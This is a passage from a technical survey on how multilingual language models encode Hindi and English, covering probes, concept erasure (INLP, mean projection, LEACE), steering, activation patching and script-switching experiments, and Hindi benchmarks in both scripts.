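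They point out that nobody knows a hidden state's true internal language, so the comparison can't show which method is right. The classifier had to choose a language even for garbled continuations, which may account for some of the English. The GMM may be overconfident because it treats coordinates as independent within each language. If 500 coordinates each favor Hindi by only 0.02 in log-odds, the total is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. When the coordinates are correlated, that total counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

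A GMM fitted to labeled text is also a language-identification probe, so its clusters could reflect script rather than language. Bayazit and colleagues respond that their results are consistent across subject areas. This helps rule out topic but not script, because the Hindi questions were in Devanagari in every subject. Applying the same GMM to romanized Hindi would test the script explanation directly.

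### When Devanagari decodes to bytes

Hindi is hard to decode this way because newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, can split a Devanagari character into pieces of its three bytes. The letter क consists of the bytes E0, A4 and 95 (in hexadecimal), and the first two also begin every other Devanagari consonant. If the most likely token is the piece E0 A4, the researcher knows that the model is about to write Devanagari but not which word, or whether it is Hindi or Marathi. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrated their results with the older Llama-2-13B because its tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole.

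Whole characters can also be ambiguous between languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) separates tokens only into English and non-English for its Japanese models, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters. Hindi and Marathi, which are both written in Devanagari, would also have to be grouped together unless the researcher scores complete words.

Zhong and colleagues score complete words by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens at a given layer, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. This identifies the word but puts languages with more tokens per word at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token *book* scores 0.8, while किताब, split into five tokens at one per character, scores 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The English word would appear to dominate only because it has fewer tokens. Comparing only words with the same number of tokens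 in both languages would remove this bias, but it would also exclude much of the Hindi vocabulary.

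## Testing whether the model uses the language signal

Probes and the logit lens leave the model's computation unchanged, so neither can show whether the model uses the information they find. To test this, a researcher changes the hidden states, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and checks whether the output changes.

### Why a decodable signal may have no effect

A coordinate of a hidden state affects the output only if later layers give it some weight. In the toy model with a script coordinate and a language coordinate, suppose every later layer multiplies the language coordinate by zero. A probe trained on all four kinds of text would still identify the language perfectly, but changing that coordinate would not change the output.

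Real models likely contain unused differences of this kind. Even an untrained network's hidden states probably separate native-script Hindi from English, though the network can't do anything useful with the difference. Some of the differences a probe finds in a trained model may also be unused.

### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction from every hidden state, just as the script direction was removed earlier. The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every text, so the probe can't tell the languages apart. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the same information often survives elsewhere in the hidden state, so we can't conclude that the model needs the language signal if its output gets worse, or that it doesn't use the signal if nothing changes.

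To see why, suppose that two coordinates both record the language, with 1 for Hindi and −1 for English. Hindi texts are at (1, 1) and English ones at (−1, −1). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, removing its direction moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second coordinate and classify every text correctly. What happens to the output depends on which copy the later layers use:

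| Later layers use | Output after removal | Tempting conclusion | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first copy | Changes | The model can't work without language information | The information is still there |
| The second copy | Stays the same | The model doesn't use language information | It does |
| Either copy | Stays the same | The model doesn't use language information | It does |

Removing a probe's direction can leave language information behind when the model holds two copies of it and one is noisier. If the copies are identical, a regularized probe weights them equally, and removing its direction erases both. But suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.3 in the second. The best probe then weights them 9 to 1. Removing the direction (9, 1) moves the average Hindi text to about (−0.10, 0.88) and the average English text to the opposite point, so a new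 probe would still classify about 99.8% of texts correctly.

Jiang found that a retrained probe could usually recover a signal after an intervention meant to remove it. The experiments used small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, a probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after retraining. Across 60 trained networks, 58 of the retrained probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. None of these tasks involved identifying a language, but retraining a probe after the removal is just as easy for Hindi and English. If the new probe can still separate them, the intervention hasn't tested whether the model needs the signal.

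Standardizing the coordinates can also produce a probe direction whose removal changes almost nothing. To apply a probe's weights to the original hidden states, a researcher divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives very large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In one pretrained network, the hidden states varied no more along Jiang's probe direction than along a random one, so the near-zero effect of removing it was uninformative.

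### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with redundant copies by repeating the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The directions are perpendicular to one another, so if *u<sub>i</sub>* is the direction from round *i*, scaled to length 1, the result is

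$$h^N = h - \sum_i (u_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender in word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so a model may be able to use information that INLP doesn't remove.

Jiang's results show how much the choice of method can matter. On two tasks, removing a single probe direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the INLP directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten task-architecture combinations, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. In one network, a new probe performed near chance after INLP removed 23 directions, but the network still solved its task. That is much better evidence that a network doesn't need a linear signal than finding that its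 output doesn't change after removing one direction.

### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP has a cost, because each round also removes whatever else the hidden states encode along that direction. Mean projection removes just one direction, the difference between the average Hindi and the average English hidden state:

$$d = \mu_H - \mu_E, \qquad h' = h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

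One projection can be enough because it makes the two averages equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average. Equal averages rule out a better classifier because a linear classifier's average output on a language's texts equals its output at that language's average. If Hindi and English have the same average, the classifier therefore has the same average output on both. For a convex loss, such as the one used to train probes, the average loss on each language is at least the loss at that output, so guessing that output for every text does at least as well.

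In the example with two noisy copies, *d* is (2, 2), and removing it moves both averages to (0, 0). A linear probe can then use neither copy. Jiang's warning therefore applies to the direction a probe happens to use, not to every intervention on a single direction.

The guarantee covers only the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts better than chance when its averages for the two languages are equal. Suppose all English texts score 0, while three quarters of Hindi texts score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but calling every text that scores below −0.5 Hindi classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly. A researcher should therefore also check the accuracy and ranking score of a new probe.

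LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. For two languages, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{d \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d \cdot \Sigma^{-1}d}\,d$$

where *μ* is the average of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Like mean projection, LEACE moves each hidden state along *d*, but it chooses the distance differently. In the example, it estimates the language mostly from the less noisy copy and then subtracts that estimate from both.

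Removing the signal at one layer may not be enough, because attention in the next layer can copy it back from other tokens. The researcher should remove it at every token. *LEACE* also describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which removes the signal from each layer in turn.

### Steering and patching

Removal tests whether the model can do without a signal. Steering tests whether changing the signal changes the output in the expected way:

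$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_H - \mu_E)$$

Setting α = 1 moves the average English hidden state to the average Hindi one. A larger α may have a stronger effect, but it can also push hidden states outside the range in which the model works normally.

Activation patching, the method that Saji and colleagues used to compare the two spellings of Hindi words, can replace the output *a<sub>c</sub>* of any component *c*, such as a layer or part of one:

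$$a_c(\text{English run}) \leftarrow a_c(\text{Hindi run})$$

Patching can show which component is responsible for an effect, and it uses values the model itself produced. However, it copies everything the component encodes, including the meaning of the Hindi text. Using translations of the same sentence limits this problem.

### Telling a specific effect from general damage

Any large enough change to the hidden states will make a model worse, so a researcher needs to compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. A removal test is compared with removing the same number of random directions, and a steering test with adding a random vector of the same length. A single random direction can be too easy a comparison, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it carries on average only 1/4,096 of the total variance. Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance was within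 20% of the probe direction's.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) applied the random-direction control to all three removal methods. They removed grammatical information from BERT's hidden states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without any removal, accuracy was 94.1%. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy after removing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

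| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Basic parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did even more damage than INLP, so those two INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses the property, even though INLP appears to have by far the largest effect. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control every time. They also changed the hidden states less, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.80, while INLP's fell to 0.31 for grammatical relations.

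These properties had between 12 and 45 categories, and INLP removed several hundred directions for each. Separating Hindi from English takes only one direction per round, so INLP should do less damage there, though it may still do too much.

As another control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical labels back to the altered hidden states. Accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for mean projection and LEACE. They take this as evidence that the missing labels had caused the drop. But the restored versions did better than the original model, and this test used a different output layer, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

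The researcher should also check how the intervention affects unrelated languages and tasks. Steering toward Hindi should raise the probability of Hindi words but not Korean words, and the resulting text should still make sense.

### Pushing a word from one language to another

The most direct test of language identity on Hindi is *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald, 2023). Srinivasan and colleagues used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar model from Facebook that covers 100 languages. Both predict a missing word from the words around it. As the paper notes, this wasn't the first intervention of its kind. In *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), Gonen and colleagues used INLP to remove the difference between English and other languages from multilingual BERT, which made its predictions less likely to be English.

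Srinivasan and colleagues paired English with Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Finnish. For each pair, they trained classifiers to identify the language of single tokens from the last layer. They then used a method called AlterRep, which splits a hidden state into the part that INLP would keep and the part it would remove, and turns the second part toward the chosen language:

$$h' = h^N + \alpha \sum_i |u_i \cdot h|\,u_i$$

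Each *u<sub>i</sub>* points toward Hindi. With α = 3, the paper's value, a component of −0.5 on the English side becomes 1.5 on the Hindi side.

One of their examples is "I ate a cherry" with the last word hidden. Pushing the hidden state toward Spanish should make *cereza* ("cherry") more likely and *cherry* less likely. They also tracked random words from both languages and a third. The table combines all four language pairs and shows how often probabilities moved as expected when the push was away from the sentence's language.

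| Words | Expected change | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of the correct word | Rise | 98% | 92% |
| Random words of the language pushed toward | Rise | 98% | 92% |
| Correct word | Fall | 98% | 99% |
| Random words of the sentence's language | Fall | 93% | 96% |

Srinivasan and colleagues describe words from the third language as largely unaffected. The changes were small, but in multilingual BERT, pushing a sentence further toward its own language made third-language words less likely 90% of the time, whereas random variation would do so about 50% of the time.

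A second experiment used sentences in which 30% of the words came from another language. One of the language pairs, Hindi and Korean, did not include English. The results were similar.

The push made the whole language more likely, but the translation of the correct word rose no more reliably than random words did. In one English sentence, the most likely words changed from *friend*, *house* and *dream* to a list that included the Spanish function words *la* and *del*. Gonen and colleagues, by contrast, obtained translations by subtracting one language's average and adding another's. Multiplying the components by three may have destroyed details that a simple shift preserves.

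The experiment is good evidence that these models' outputs depend on a linear language signal. The signal can't be purely about script, because the method worked equally well for English and Finnish, which share an alphabet. For Hindi and English, however, the push may have acted partly or entirely through the script. Using Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, as the third language would test this. If a push toward Hindi raised the probability of the Marathi word आहे ("is") as much as that of the Hindi है, it would be a push toward Devanagari rather than toward Hindi specifically.

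The experiment gives less evidence about whether the models need the signal. Reducing the language classifier to chance in XLM-R took about 32 rounds of INLP, after which the model produced gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore stopped after 4 rounds in the first experiment and 16 in the second, which left some language information. The gibberish could mean that XLM-R depends heavily on language information, or that the 32 rounds destroyed other information too. Mean projection or LEACE would be a better test.

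### Switching Hindi between scripts

The experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues on Hindi and Arabic separate script from language more cleanly. Besides measuring how separable the scripts are, they steered each layer along the difference between romanized and native-script text in the same language. In the notation for the four kinds of text, the Hindi direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{HL} - \mu_{HD}}{\lVert \mu_{HL} - \mu_{HD} \rVert}$$

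They added α*v* to the hidden states of all layers while the model generated 60 tokens, using 70 test prompts that they hadn't used to compute the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.25 switched the script of most answers. When asked in Devanagari how to improve one's time management, the model answered in ordinary romanized Hindi, beginning *Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye* ("to improve your time management skills"). Switching from Latin letters to Devanagari worked at lower strengths and more reliably than the reverse.

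The direction seems to distinguish Latin letters from all other scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the Hindi and Arabic directions and applied the result to other languages. The averaged direction turned text in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The opposite direction led to different scripts, sometimes moving Polish toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai and French toward Arabic.

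They then looked for the components responsible. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own update to the hidden state. Using 50 pairs of sentences, Gurgurov and colleagues patched one head at a time from a run in one script into a run in the other. They measured the change in

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{native}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{Latin}} e^{z_t}$$

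where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the model's score for token *t*, and each sum covers the tokens that begin with a letter of that script. An increase of 2 in *m* multiplies the odds of native script by about 7.4. A few heads between layers 20 and 30 had large effects when patched from Devanagari into Latin runs. In the other direction, many heads had small effects and none stood out.

Patching the five strongest heads together gave these results on the 70 Hindi prompts:

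| When the heads were patched | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| At every generated token | 100% | 77% |
| At the first token only | 36% | 4% |

Patching five random heads or the five weakest heads never switched the script, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. Patching only two or three of the chosen five also mostly failed. The gap between the two rows shows that the model doesn't permanently fix the script at the first token.

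These heads are enough to switch the script, but the model can usually write Devanagari without them. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the outputs of the ten strongest heads to zero, 80% of the answers to Devanagari prompts stayed in Devanagari and the other 20% switched to Latin letters. This is another example of the problem of redundant copies, and a researcher who had only zeroed the heads might have concluded that they hardly matter.

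Gurgurov and colleagues take the 20% as a sign that Latin script is the model's default. They support this by applying the logit lens while models converted Malayalam and Greek words into other scripts. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of the romanized form *kaduva* appeared first, in the middle and upper layers. Such pieces were more common than in the translation tasks Saji and colleagues studied. But Gurgurov and colleagues caution that the logit lens shows only what can be decoded, so it isn't evidence that the model needs the romanized form to produce the Devanagari one.

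### When changing the script changes the language

The same heads also controlled the script of most other languages that Gurgurov and colleagues tried, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. For each language, they copied activations from native-script and romanized prompts in that language, so the result does not show that the same activation values would work across languages.

Their published Marathi examples raise a question about how separate script and language are. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the Marathi prompt for "Tell me a short story" and patched ten heads. The program that checked the answers looked only at their script, but the language changed too:

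| Prompt | Language of the normal answer | Language after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi in Devanagari | Marathi | Hindi, in Latin letters |
| Marathi in Latin letters | Hindi | Marathi, in Devanagari |

In its normal answer to the romanized prompt, the model offered something that takes five or six ingredients instead of a story, probably because *gosht*, the romanized Marathi word for "story", is also the Hindi word for "meat". The model seems to have mistaken romanized Marathi for Hindi, which is plausible because web collections contain so little romanized Marathi.

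These two examples show that an intervention on script can also change the language, and that counting letters won't reveal the change. They are too few to show how often this happens. Someone should run a language classifier on all the patched outputs, preferably one that recognizes romanized Marathi.

### Script signals in speech models

In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text.

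Serbian speech can be correctly transcribed in either Cyrillic or Latin script. Shim and colleagues had Whisper transcribe the same recordings twice, using a short text prompt to encourage one script or the other. They averaged the decoder's activations for each script over ten recordings and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. A vector computed from a single recording could also steer the output script.

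The Serbian vector also romanized other languages. The output matched a reference romanization by 69% for Hindi speech and 67% for Russian, measured by how many characters had to change. The Hindi score probably understates the quality, because the reference came from a conversion program that writes vowels Hindi speakers don't pronounce. For example, Whisper wrote *jiska matlab* ("which means") where the program had *jisakaa matalab*.

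Sound has no script, so the vector can't be a record of how the input was written. But the decoder also processes the text prompt and the words it has already produced, and both have a script. Shim and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify the script in every decoder layer. They averaged the activations over the transcribed tokens, so the probe could have detected the script of those tokens rather than a signal that determines what the decoder writes next.

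### The language of the input and the language of the output

A language-identification probe is meant to classify text the model has read, but the interventions on Hindi described here controlled the text it produced. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the last layer at the position of a missing word, where the hidden state mainly serves to predict that word. Gurgurov and colleagues and Shim and colleagues both measured the script of generated text. Even for their neuron replacements, Verma and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the next token.

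A model usually continues in the language it has just read, so the input and output languages are the same in ordinary text. A probe trained on such text could detect either one, just as a probe trained on native-script text could detect either script or language. The input and output languages differ in prompts that ask for an English answer to a Hindi question, or a Hindi answer to an English question. A probe for the input language should label the Hindi question as Hindi whichever language the answer will be in.

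Testing whether the model uses the input's language requires an output that depends on that language while the script and the output language stay fixed. Words spelled the same in English and romanized Hindi make this possible. For example, *do* is an English verb and also the usual romanization of दो, the Hindi word for "two". A model asked to translate *do* into French should give *faire* if it treats the word as English and *deux* if it treats it as Hindi.

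The researcher could put *do* in an English sentence, ask for its French translation, and steer only the hidden states of that word, from an early layer on:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{HL} - \mu_{EL})$$

Both averages come from text in Latin letters, and the answer is in French either way. If *deux* becomes more likely relative to *faire*, and a random vector of the same length doesn't have this effect, the model is using a signal for the input's language. The averages should come from sentences without *do* or any word for "two", so that the steering vector can't supply the answer. Patching would be less suitable, because hidden states copied from a Hindi sentence containing *do* would also carry the meaning "two".

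## What separation shows about understanding

A model could be bad at Hindi even if steering the word *do* toward Hindi changed its French translation from *faire* to *deux*. Here, understanding a Hindi text means being able to use its content, for example to answer questions about it, translate it or follow its instructions.

### Separation and understanding can come apart

The Unicode rule can't translate a word, and a neural network that separates Hindi from English could be just as limited. If a researcher trained a network from scratch only to output "Hindi" or "English", its hidden states would separate the languages, but its training wouldn't require it to represent what a sentence is about.

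Suppose that a model is fluent in both languages and represents content the same way in both, using 4,095 of its 4,096 coordinates. It uses the last coordinate to mark the language of its reply, with 0.1 for Hindi and −0.1 for English. If noise in that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02, a probe classifies practically every text correctly. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the probe is right only 84% of the time, although the content coordinates haven't changed. A model that solves word problems and replies only in digits doesn't need a language marker, so a probe on its late layers could perform at chance even if every answer is correct.

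These cases show that neither property implies the other, but the two may still be correlated. A model trained on more Hindi text will probably be better at Hindi, and it may also separate the languages more clearly.

### Why a model needs some language-specific structure

The best argument for treating separation as evidence of competence is that writing Hindi takes more than knowing what content to express. To produce किताब बहुत अच्छी है ("the book is very good"), a model has to put the verb last and use अच्छी instead of the masculine अच्छा to match the feminine noun किताब. English has neither rule. The model also has to keep choosing Hindi words until the answer ends. Reading can require language-specific information too, since *do* means "two" only if the text is Hindi.

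A model writing Hindi must differ internally from one writing English. If no probe could find a difference at any layer or token, the problem would more likely be with the probes. But the difference can be small, because the model's weights can contain the rules of Hindi grammar and one marker in the hidden state can select them. Detecting that marker doesn't show how good the rules are. The difference also doesn't have to be large in every layer. The logit lens finds English words in middle layers, which is compatible with those layers holding content that languages share.

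A model can also preserve content while failing to use the right language. *The Invisible Gap* asked four models to rewrite 142 English exchanges in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English response unchanged in 3 Hindi, 16 Telugu and 19 Kannada cases. On a standard measure of similarity to the English original, the 16 English copies returned for Telugu scored a perfect 1.00, while Qwen's actual romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Matching content therefore doesn't show that a model can write a language.

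Evidence of understanding would be stronger if the same content could be recovered from Hindi and English hidden states, a probe for that content trained on one language worked on the other, and the model performed well on Hindi tasks in both Devanagari and Latin script.

### Subtracting each language's average

In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), Libovický, Rosa and Fraser tested whether subtracting each language's average vector, as they did in their 2019 experiment, also makes translations easier to match. They call this step centering. If a sentence's vector is the sum of a part shared by all sentences in its language and a part that depends on its meaning, centering should remove the first part and leave mostly the second.

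In this made-up example, each language has one sentence about a book and one about cricket:

| Sentence | Original vector | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| English, book | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| English, cricket | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Hindi, book | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Hindi, cricket | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |

The second coordinate of the original vectors separates the languages perfectly. But the Hindi book sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with its translation and 0.99 with the English cricket sentence, so a search for the most similar English vector finds the cricket sentence instead of the translation. The English average is (2, 2) and the Hindi average is (0, 3). Subtracting each language's average from its vectors makes each sentence's vector identical to its translation's, and no probe can then tell the languages apart.

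Libovický and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify 73 languages from averaged hidden states. They also used cosine similarity to search for each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, and averaged the results over 30 language pairs. They tested multilingual BERT, XLM-R, DistilmBERT (a smaller copy of multilingual BERT) and UDify (a version of multilingual BERT that other researchers had trained further to analyze grammar).

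| Model | Language identified | After centering | Translation found | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 96.0% | 85.3% | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| XLM-R | 95.0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| DistilmBERT | 95.3% | 82.6% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| UDify | 95.9% | 85.4% | 31.4% | 56.4% |

Centering lowered language identification and improved translation matching in every model. With the original vectors, the models' language-identification scores differ by only one point, but the share of translations found ranges from 31.4% to 88.3%. A researcher could not have guessed from the language-identification scores alone which model matched translations best.

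However, the content can be present even when the matching score is low. When Libovický and colleagues fitted a linear map from each language's vectors to the English ones, they found 90.6% of translations using UDify. The vectors contained the content, but comparing them without the map didn't reveal it.

The 85.3% accuracy that remains after centering is surprisingly high, given the LEACE proof about languages with equal averages. With word vectors that don't depend on context, accuracy did fall to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3% for 44 languages. For BERT, the subtracted averages may have differed slightly from those of the classifier's training vectors, perhaps because they came from fewer sentences. Centering clearly lowers accuracy, but the size of the drop is less reliable. The paper also lists Hindi among its languages for translation matching, but its results by language pair include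 Spanish instead, so they don't show how well centering works for Hindi.

These results are a reason not to treat a wide separation as evidence of competence. A language-identification probe partly detects a shift that makes translations harder to match. In the example, moving the Hindi sentences farther along the second coordinate would make them easier for the probe to identify without adding any content.

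### What fine-tuning does to language clusters

In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to language information when a model learns a task. They further trained one version of multilingual BERT to label parts of speech and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only English examples. They then tested both on many languages, including Hindi.

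Before this training, the hidden states of the test texts clustered by language, and afterwards they clustered by the answer to the task. In the inference experiment, the agreement between automatically detected clusters and languages fell from 35.1% to 6.8%.

Tanti and colleagues also tried two methods of removing language information during training. Gradient reversal trains a language classifier while changing BERT to make that classifier worse. Entropy maximization changes BERT so that the classifier gives every language a similar probability. The last two columns show the results.

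| F1 (%) | Original BERT | Fine-tuned | Gradient reversal | Entropy maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 51.2 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Language of Wikipedia text | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Inference | 29.7 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Language of Wikipedia text | 97.0 | 97.2 | 1.5 | 54.3 |

Each language score belongs to the model in the row above it. In the inference experiment, a linear classifier could still identify the language of Wikipedia text almost perfectly after fine-tuning, so the model kept that information even though the clusters had disappeared. In the part-of-speech experiment, language identification seems to have collapsed, but the classifier may be responsible. Tanti and colleagues trained it with the settings that worked best for the main task, so its learning rate was 0.001 before fine-tuning and 0.1 afterwards. The higher rate may have kept it from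 learning. In the inference experiment, the rate was 0.01 both times.

The inference score more than doubled while the language clusters mostly disappeared, so clear clusters are not a sign of competence. Deliberately removing language information lowered the task scores by 2.8 to 6.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the argument that a model needs some language-specific structure, but it isn't strong evidence because BERT's own learning rate was 10 to 100 times lower in those runs, so it may have learned less about the task.

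Tanti and colleagues also distinguish language neutrality from language confusion, which helps explain why these methods didn't improve performance. A representation is language-neutral if a sentence and its translation have nearly the same vector. Language confusion requires only that the language can't be identified, and a method can achieve it without bringing translations closer together. Centering improved translation matching, whereas these methods only penalized the model for making the language identifiable.

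### A truthfulness probe on Hinglish

If a model represents content the same way in two languages, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested this with linear probes that predict whether a model's answer is faithful to a given passage. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 2,242 questions in Hindi, 1,190 in English and 2,242 in Hinglish. Singh trained the probes on the hidden states for Hindi or English and tested them on Hinglish.

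The table gives each probe's ranking score (AUROC) for faithful against unfaithful answers, with 0.5 expected by chance:

| Model and token | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, last answer token | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Llama-3.1, last prompt token | 0.898 | 0.953 |
| Mistral, last answer token | 0.939 | 0.991 |
| Mistral, last prompt token | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5, last answer token | 0.934 | 0.964 |
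| Qwen2.5, last prompt token | 0.876 | 0.943 |

The Hindi-trained probe did better in all six comparisons. Singh suggests this is because the Hinglish text keeps Hindi grammar and script. A program made the text by replacing some of the Hindi content words with English ones, so it isn't the romanized Hinglish that people type.

The comparison also has a data leak because the Hinglish questions are altered copies of the Hindi ones. The Hindi-trained probe's training data therefore contained every test question in nearly the same form, while the English data covered only about half of them. In four of the six cases, the Hindi-trained probe beat a probe trained on other Hinglish questions, which is easier to explain if the overlap helped. Splitting the data by question would remove this advantage.

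The classes are also very uneven. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, and fewer than 1% of its Hinglish answers did. With about 20 faithful answers, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, larger than the 0.022 difference at Mistral's last prompt token. Llama's results are more reliable because about 24% of its answers in both Hindi and Hinglish counted as faithful.

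The labels may not measure truthfulness well either. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer. A correct answer in English would fail this test if the reference was in Hindi. If Mistral often answered Hindi questions in English, a probe could score well just by detecting the answer's language. Singh's English-trained probes also scored higher on Hinglish than on English in all six cases, so the Hinglish labels must have been easier to predict. Checking the script of the answers would be a good first step.

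The study is therefore weak evidence that Hindi and Hinglish share a representation of truth. It doesn't show that the models are competent in Hindi. By the same measure, Llama's answers were faithful 86.4% of the time in English and 24.2% of the time in Hindi.

### When a probe does better than the model

A probe can recover an answer that the model itself doesn't give. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis by Ramos Fernandez (2026), tests two models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Olmo 3 7B was trained almost entirely on English text, while Tiny Aya was trained on many languages. The thesis compares the models' answers with those of linear probes on the final layer.

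| F1 | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo's answers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Probe on Olmo | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Aya's answers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Probe on Aya | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

In Japanese, Olmo did worse than it would have by always giving the most common answer, yet the probe did almost as well as it did in Spanish. Ramos Fernandez suggests that Olmo may represent the relation between the sentences without being able to follow the Japanese instructions or produce the right Japanese word.

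The probe also had an easier task. It learned from 4,439 labeled pairs and only had to choose among three labels, while the model had to answer in words. Shared vocabulary may have helped it too. In the Japanese data, the two sentences shared 60.5% of their words on average when one followed from the other, but only 26.5% when they were unrelated. A probe could use repeated words to tell these cases apart without any representation of inference. So the probe did outperform the model's answers, but this doesn't prove that Olmo understands more Japanese than those answers suggest.

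Ramos Fernandez also tested how well probes transfer across languages. Transfer was best in the middle layers and worst to and from Japanese, even in Aya. The thesis suggests that both script and language structure contribute. Running the same experiment on Hindi in both scripts could show how much is due to script. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found lower probe accuracy and less similar probe directions in languages with less training data, so the amount of data probably matters too.

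### How well models handle Hindi in each script

For practical purposes, the most important evidence is what a model can do with Hindi as people write it. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examines WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organization, whose Hindi-speaking users wrote 83% of their messages in Latin letters. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency or too vague to judge. One romanized Hindi message, *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o labeled it too vague, although its explanation correctly described the message as a general inquiry.

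Across five Indian languages and Nepali, the best models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. The real messages differed in content as well as script, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. The average gap on these matched prompts was 5.4 points. Converting the real romanized messages to native script closed most or all of the gap:

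| Score on real messages, all languages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Romanized | 75.9% | 70.5% |
| Romanized, then converted to native script | 80.1% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o did the conversion, so it may also have corrected spelling and clarified some messages. Even so, the result shows that the romanized messages contained enough information for the models to do better.

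Khullar and colleagues then used another model to judge whether Qwen3-32B's written reasoning reflected an understanding of each romanized message it had mislabeled. For Hindi, the judge found adequate understanding in 72.6% of the errors on real messages and 91.8% of those on the matched prompts. For Telugu, the shares were 26.1% and 30.9%. Qwen3-32B seems to have extracted the content of most of these Hindi messages but not used it reliably. This interpretation depends on one model's judgment of another's written reasoning, which may not reflect how Qwen3-32B reached its label. A language-identification probe would miss the problem, because it could label every message as Hindi whether or not Qwen3-32B used the content.

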